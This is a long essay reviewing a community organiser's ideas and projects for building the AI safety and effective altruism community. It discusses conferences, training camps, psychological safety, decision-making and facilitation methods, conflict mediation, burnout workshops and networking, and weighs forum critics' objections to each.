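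Other organisers ran the conferences that followed. AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research held one in Japan in 2024, partly to introduce Japanese researchers to technical safety work (Blaine, 2024, *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*). This was also the kind of outreach in neglected countries that Seehrich wanted. In July 2024, experts from universities, companies, governments and non-profits met for a day in Vienna and then held an informal unconference (Tan, 2024, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*). This was close to the senior retreat Seehrich had in mind, but shorter.

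The closest match to the global conference was the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held in February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the meeting ended with a ten-point call to action. The conference probably gave the field more of the credibility Seehrich wanted than an EA event could have. A year later the association was preparing a second conference in Paris, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

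ML4Good has grown much as Seehrich hoped. In spring 2026 it offered free eight-day camps in Western and Central Europe, Canada and South Africa. For the autumn, it scheduled four camps of about 20 people each in Britain and France, including two on governance and strategy, and planned another in East Asia. Its graduates have gone on to the European Commission and Britain's AI Safety Institute, among other places, and some have gone on to more training at MATS.

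Seehrich had also asked for a maintained list of field-building ideas, and Bryce Robertson later wrote that AISafety.com now had one. According to *AISafety.com Resources for AI Safety*, the site began with volunteers and one founder's own money. It now receives about $100,000 a year from a grantmaker, enough for one full-time and one part-time salary. Robertson reviews the project list every three months and asks the owners of active projects for updates every six. The Future Funding List had lacked this regular upkeep, which evidently requires paid staff even for a small directory.

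The site's list, *Volunteer projects* (2026), includes the frugality guide, almost in Seehrich's words, with an owner and the status "Active". The idea has had some support elsewhere. In *Spending on Ourselves*, jefftk (2025) observed that people in EA were thinking about frugality again after FTX. The list still has no owner for an international network to connect people and organisations, which resembles the coordinator proposal, or for a project to help capabilities researchers move into safety.

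*Volunteer projects* has many more websites, feeds and chatbots than Seehrich's list. It also has several campaigns aimed at voters and politicians, whom Seehrich hardly mentioned. It has no conference, senior retreat or grant-writing service, perhaps because volunteers can't easily run those. Of its 34 entries, 17 are active, three are paused and 14 are looking for an owner, so ideas seem easier to find than people to carry them out. One of the 14 is a network of off-grid houses where people would live and work together, and *Volunteer projects* advises whoever takes it on to talk to CEEALAR.

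## Psychological safety, conflict and social skills in the community

Many of the projects on the 2023 list would bring people in AI safety together. Seehrich also wrote about how a group can work well once people have met, mainly in *Crafting the Community*, a sequence of four EA Forum essays from around 2023. The essays are for people who run EA groups, but a research team could use most of the methods too.

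### Psychological safety and Google's teams

EA organisers distinguish between community building, which serves the people in a group, and movement building, which serves the cause. In *Psychological safety as the yardstick of good EA movement building*, Seehrich writes that when a new group has a lovely atmosphere but nobody does the reading, the organisers often begin to doubt their impact, drop the pub meetups and offer only career fellowships and one-to-one talks. Seehrich thinks this is usually a mistake, because people who feel at ease with one another start projects of their own.

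Psychological safety is the shared belief in a group that members can admit mistakes, ask questions and disagree without punishment. Seehrich thought several features of EA worked against it. People who were used to being the cleverest in a group no longer were. Many wanted jobs at EA organisations, so any chat at a conference could feel like a job interview. Members also talked about "weirdness points", the idea that a person can behave oddly only so much before others stop listening. Seehrich thought the idea was useful but harmful to spread in a community with many neurodivergent people, unless organisers also did a lot to make them feel safe.

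The evidence from Berlin was encouraging but limited. Too few people wanted a career reflection group for one to start, but about 14 came to the first LGBTQ+ meetup, including at least two who had never been to an EA Berlin event. One member, who was thinking of organising retreats, texted Seehrich at midnight to ask how much field-building AI safety still needed. Seehrich acknowledged, however, that people who wanted something other than social events might not have said so.

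The only research Seehrich cited was Project Aristotle, Google's study of what made its best teams successful. Google's researchers named five factors, with psychological safety first, followed by dependability, clear roles and goals, work the team finds meaningful, and the sense that the work makes a difference. They concluded that how a team worked together mattered more than who was on it.

One commenter objected that Google had mostly defined success as employee satisfaction and culture. Sales were one of four measures, but Google had not published the measures' weights or, as far as the commenter could tell, any numerical results. If success partly means that team members like the culture, it is unsurprising that members of successful teams feel safe. The commenter also argued that hindsight distorts employees' answers. Employees whose idea was rejected remember the manager as leaving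 no room for ideas if it later proves brilliant, but as giving helpful feedback if it proves bad. Finally, the commenter mentioned a review of healthcare studies in which, by their count, only nine of 62 papers found a significant effect of psychological safety. Seehrich conceded that "that bit of evidence" no longer held.

Another commenter pointed out that Google hires only very able and conscientious people. Ability therefore can't explain much of the difference between its teams, just as height explains little about who does well in professional basketball. Linch, who had worked at Google, answered that EA is selective too, so the result might still apply there.

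That is a fair reply, but a movement differs from a work team in other ways. A Google team has a common task and a manager who can protect someone who admits a mistake. The organiser of an EA meetup can't offer that protection, because one of the listeners may later assess the speaker's grant application. A warm atmosphere doesn't remove that risk and may lead people to forget it.

### Initiative and the Advice Process

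A group can also be too comfortable. In *Scaling Agentyness*, Seehrich uses a distinction by Amy Edmondson, who studies psychological safety at work. People learn best when they feel safe and are also motivated and held accountable. If they feel safe but have little motivation or accountability, they stay in a comfort zone. They become anxious if they are under pressure but don't feel safe, and apathetic if they have neither safety nor pressure.

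"Agentyness" is community slang for the habit of acting on one's own initiative. Seehrich argues that most people have it until schools and conventional companies train it out of them. A friend of Seehrich's went to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, hoping to hear how her mathematics could help. The staff explained the alignment problem, gave her some open questions and asked her to try to solve the problem herself, and she went off to work on it.

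In Berlin, Seehrich handed tasks over to volunteers. When a volunteer suggested something worthwhile, Seehrich often cited a lack of time and asked whether the volunteer wanted to try it. If they agreed, Seehrich asked how to support them and gave little advice on how to do it. Afterwards the organisers reviewed the event together as equals. Seehrich thought that close supervision might make a single event 5% smoother but would take away some of the volunteer's motivation each time.

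Seehrich recommended making decisions through the Advice Process, which Frederic Laloux describes in the management book *Reinventing Organizations*. The organisers of Burning Nest, a Burning Man-style festival, also use it. Anyone may make any decision, but they must first consult the people it will affect and those who know the subject. They must listen honestly, but can then decide against the advice. For example, someone who wants to move an AI safety retreat from a weekend to working days would ask the likely participants, their employers, the funder and somebody who has run such a retreat. They would not need anyone's approval, though the funder could presumably withdraw the money.

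Seehrich preferred this to both hierarchy and consensus. In a hierarchy, people tell their superiors what they want to hear, so those at the top make rules without knowing what is going on. In left-wing groups Seehrich had belonged to, consensus had led to endless deadlock and a lot of time in meetings about things most attendees didn't care about.

Seehrich also hoped the Advice Process would reduce the "unilateralist's curse", the danger that when many people could each start a harmful project, the one who most underestimates the harm will go ahead. If ten people separately consider such a project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it is a good idea, the chance that at least one starts it is about 65%. The process would make that person hear the other nine, which should help, but it leaves the decision with the person most likely to be wrong. Seehrich made an exception for dangerous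 information, where asking widely for advice can itself do harm. For other risky projects in AI safety, a group might reasonably want a veto.

The essay also praises "heroic responsibility", an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. A person with heroic responsibility makes sure the job gets done whatever happens, and can't pass the blame to a teacher or a rule. This conflicts with psychological safety, because people who believe every failure is their own fault will find it harder to admit one. They are probably also more likely to burn out.

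### How to run a meeting

*Lessons from ten years of facilitation experience* is the most practical of the four essays. By then, Seehrich had spent more than 1,000 hours leading groups, including teacher trainees, student activists and Esperantists, and described the evidence as "anecdotal but strong". The main claim is that newcomers silently ask whether the others will like them, whether they are safe and whether the event will be worth their time, and that they only half listen until they have answers.

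For an ordinary evening event, Seehrich tries to do three things in the first 30 minutes. The host greets everyone personally. Participants then talk in pairs about a question such as what they hope to get out of the evening. Each person speaks for two minutes while the other just listens. Finally, in groups of up to 25, everyone gives their name and one thing they would like the others to know. Seehrich goes first and mentions something slightly more personal than people expect, such as having slept badly after working half the night.

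More personal workshops also need rules, and Seehrich asks everyone to agree to them with a nod or a thumbs-up. Participants may adapt or leave any exercise, but should be considerate of others when they do. They may ask the group to keep something confidential. If a group will meet for longer than a weekend, Seehrich has the members write their own rules by asking them what they want to uphold and what should not happen.

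Seehrich thinks 15 to 30 people cannot have a proper discussion together. They should spend most of the time in groups of three or four, or two or three if the subject is emotional, and come back together only for short reports. If somebody talks too much, the facilitator can ask them to finish their sentence and choose the next speaker. At the end, each person says in one to three sentences what mattered most to them, or names a next step.

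Much of this is sensible and easy to try, and if it fails, the group loses only a few minutes. Some exercises can go wrong more seriously. At 23, Seehrich had teacher trainees in a compulsory seminar gaze into each other's eyes for a long time, and learned that some people dislike this. Permission to leave an exercise means less when attendance is compulsory or the participants' employer is in the room.

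### Tools for conflict

Seehrich published *EA is going through a bunch of conflict* on 29 January 2023, during a bitter argument over an old email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Seehrich feared that many competent people would leave if neither side felt heard. Seehrich wanted members to talk to each other in their local groups instead of fighting the leadership anonymously online.

The first tool, "Rule 0", is to treat feeling queasy about raising something with somebody as a sign that one should try to raise it. This is good advice between equals, but when a junior researcher has a complaint about a funder, the queasiness may be an accurate warning.

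Double Crux, a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), is meant for disagreements about what is true or what to do. Each person looks for a belief that would change their mind if it proved false, and together they try to find one that matters to both. For instance, two organisers who disagree about admitting students to a retreat might discover that they both care mainly about whether this would keep senior researchers away. They can then ask some senior researchers instead of arguing.

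When the difficulty is more personal, Seehrich suggests speaking as the other person for a while. The speaker starts with superficial facts, such as "I'm 32 and work as a data scientist", then gives that person's reasons for disagreeing. Afterwards, the speaker steps out of the role and talks or writes about what they learned. Seehrich came across this in counselling training as an "evidence-backed method", but had not checked the studies.

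Seehrich also recommended authentic relating, a family of structured conversation exercises for practising openness and attention to others. Circling is a related group practice. One of the games, Hot Seat, had become a regular part of EA Germany's retreats. The exercise Seehrich found most useful for conflict is called "Withholds", after the things people have left unsaid. *Scaling Agentyness* quotes the instructions from a manual by Authentic Revolution, a company that trains facilitators:

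1. Ask the other person whether they are willing to hear something you have been holding back.
2. Explain why you want to share it, for example because you have been judging them since last week's meeting and would like to be on good terms again.
3. Describe what happened and how it affected you. You might say that they overruled you, that you felt you didn't matter, and that you then found it hard to take part.
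4. Ask how it is for them to hear this, whether they noticed the moment, and what was going on for them.
5. Let them answer, and keep taking turns until you both feel finished.

The order is sensible because the other person can refuse before hearing the complaint and has time to give their side. But the exercise deals mostly with feelings. If the complaint is that someone keeps overruling a colleague, the two still have to agree on who decides what.

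### A request for proof

Seehrich defended unproven methods more generally in *The hippies are right actually* on LessWrong, arguing that every therapy now in standard use once had no scientific evidence behind it, and that new methods don't come from licensed therapists in sessions paid for by health insurance.

A critic whom other commenters called Said wanted evidence that the practices work. Said objected even to the term "psycho- and social technologies", and thought "a weird thing someone decided to try doing" would be more honest. Said argued that most such things achieve nothing, and that people may believe in them because of the placebo effect, wishful thinking or fraud. Said also doubted many established therapies. When Seehrich asked who could help people then, Said answered that perhaps nobody could.

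Seehrich replied that the post had not recommended any particular method, and gave the example of sending a sad friend a video of a dancing seal without first looking for a meta-analysis. Others answered that this was a small favour to someone Seehrich knew well, whereas therapy deals with serious problems and can do serious harm. The example therefore supports greeting people at the door without first running a controlled trial, but gives little support to a practice that asks strangers to reveal painful feelings.

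Another commenter raised survivorship bias, the mistake of looking only at the successes. If five of 100 new therapies work, all five once lacked evidence, but so did the 95 that failed. Seehrich accepted the point and added a reference to it in the post. The correction was right, and it makes the argument much weaker, because a lack of evidence doesn't help anyone tell the five from the 95. Someone in the thread also suggested that teachers of such methods should tell students their scepticism is justified and ask them to set it aside for a while.

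### The proposal to become a mediator

Seehrich also offered to help with conflicts directly. *Dissatisfied with the state of EA?* invited unhappy members to book a confidential call. It appears to be by Seehrich, since its author refers to the conflict post. One person soon booked a call, but the offer received strong downvotes, which puzzled its author.

In *Should I train to become a mediator for the EA ecosystem?*, published in August 2023, Severin (2023) asked for opinions on a bigger plan. After 6 to 12 months of grant-funded training and networking, Seehrich would mediate between individuals and within organisations, and teach people to disagree better. Seehrich knew of no one else who specialised in this, and thought some people would prefer a mediator from outside the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose community health team handled many complaints. But Seehrich recognised that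 there might be no demand, or that an outside professional might do just as well.

The commenter MathiasKB thought a long grant was an expensive first step, and suggested trying to build a simple version in two weeks and offering it to EA organisations. Seehrich had already begun to advertise pay-what-you-want mediation to private individuals, and planned to approach non-profits only after some practice. Another commenter, Larks, argued that people normally pay for their own training in skills they can use anywhere. Seehrich answered that EA should ask how valuable a trained insider would be, whatever companies usually do. That may be the right question for a donor, but Seehrich's answer doesn't explain why the donor should pay before anyone has asked for the service.

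MathiasKB also thought the websites of Authentic Revolution and a related training scheme looked "like nonsense". Seehrich disliked the sites' sales talk too, but defended the company because it had a 350-page manual and some early CFAR staff had helped found it. Neither fact is evidence that its methods resolve conflicts. Seehrich had disclosed friendships with people at the company in the earlier conflict post. Jeroen Willems added that many young people in EA had no interest in authentic relating, so a mediator would need other methods too.

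CEvans worried that a community's main mediator could become subtly powerful and that this person's biases would affect many disputes. Seehrich had no solution, but thought that one mediator was better than none and that a mediator should not steer the outcome anyway. CEvans suggested that Seehrich instead coordinate a group of outside mediators. Seehrich declined, having been miserable in earlier administrative work without guidance or financial security. Seehrich had also heard from someone familiar with many of these conflicts that organisations had trouble finding a mediator they trusted enough. This is a reasonable argument for using an insider, but it also means that the same few people would get most of the cases.

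The hardest problem, which Jason raised, was how to fund a mediator without compromising their independence. Mediators usually stay independent by having both sides share the fee, or by belonging to a panel so large that no client matters much to their income. Seehrich suggested that an EA fund or a single wealthy donor could pay for everything, but also wanted some income from outside EA. Jason replied that the mediator would then inherit the donor's conflicts of interest. If a fund provided more than 10 to 20% of the mediator's income, the mediator probably couldn't handle disputes involving the fund managers' employers, which could exclude many major organisations. The mediator would also have to show the funder results without revealing what the parties had said.

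Seehrich thought disputes inside an organisation didn't have this problem, since everyone there wants the process to go well. This seems too optimistic, because a director who hires a mediator to settle a dispute with an employee also decides whether the mediator gets more work.

By April 2025, Seehrich was advertising a smaller version to AI safety organisations. *Offer* lists team sessions, mediation between two people and individual coaching for €10 to €100 an hour, depending on the client's budget, with a free first call. Seehrich was by then a certified counselling trainer with a certificate in Theme-Centered Interaction, a method of leading groups. One commenter vouched for Seehrich as a highly skilled mediator. Charging by the hour answers the objection to a long training grant, and clients can stop if the sessions don't help. But it doesn't solve Jason's problem when only one side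 pays.

### Burnout and peer support

The same offer includes burnout prevention through Active Hope workshops, which environmental and peace activists developed in the 1970s to deal with exhaustion and despair. Seehrich ran a workshop of about 90 minutes at a Berlin EA meetup. Participants first name things they are grateful for, then say how they feel about the state of the world. Next they try to see it differently, for example by imagining a future in which things have gone well. Finally, each plans one tiny action that would make such a future more likely. Seehrich also adapted the format for people in AI safety, and wrote seven self-reflection prompts for a workshop at a LessWrong gathering in 2022.

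A workshop like this may well help someone who feels alone with their fears about AI. It can't do much for a researcher who is distressed because their grant is about to run out, and who needs money or a job more than a change of perspective.

Seehrich recommended learning from Jarred Filmer, who had tried out small peer support groups in EA. *Experimenting with microsolidarity crews* calls the case clinic the "secret ingredient" of these groups. In a case clinic, one member gets 90 minutes of attention for a problem such as imposter syndrome, a break-up or fear about an over-ambitious project. The member talks for 15 to 20 minutes while the others ask only clarifying questions. Each listener then repeats what they heard and says how it made them feel, without giving advice.

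In a field as small as AI safety, the listeners may also be colleagues, friends or future employers. Seehrich did not want EA to become purely a professional network, because people would then lose the warm conversations that help them do hard things. But Seehrich also supported firm limits, such as strongly discouraging flirting at conferences, and had praised the 2023 retreat near Berlin for keeping the personal and the professional apart. For a case clinic, I would add a general promise of confidentiality, since under Seehrich's usual rule the speaker has to remember to ask for it. It would also be safer to form the group from people who don't assess each other's work. Peers can't replace treatment, and a commenter on *The hippies are right actually* noted that some serious mental illnesses respond best to medication.

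### Networking

Seehrich's LessWrong sequence *Networking: A Game Manual* is about individual relationships. In one of its posts, *The Dunbar Playbook*, Seehrich proposes keeping track of friends in a database, as companies do with customers. The post is named after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who estimated that a person can maintain about 150 relationships.

The user lists people and gives each two numbers, one for how close the relationship is and one for how close it should be. If the numbers match, nothing needs to change. If the second is higher, the user makes a deliberate effort to get closer. For example, a researcher who rates a former colleague at two but would like a four might suggest a monthly call. If the second is lower, the user should work out what is going on and change it. Seehrich's main criterion was whether people gave a feeling of strength and community. One friend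 was flattered when Seehrich told her she was on the list, though rating friends may seem cold.

Seehrich also wrote advice for people who contact busy people, and for those who have recently become busy. A first message should help the reader judge how senior the writer is and how much background knowledge they share. For example, a newcomer to AI safety might mention having just finished an introductory course, name one of the recipient's papers they have read, and ask one question about it. Some readers worried that this advice would encourage people to message strangers at random. Seehrich had not intended that but, as an outgoing community builder, was generally happy to hear from strangers and thought the potential benefits of a short exchange far outweighed the downsides.
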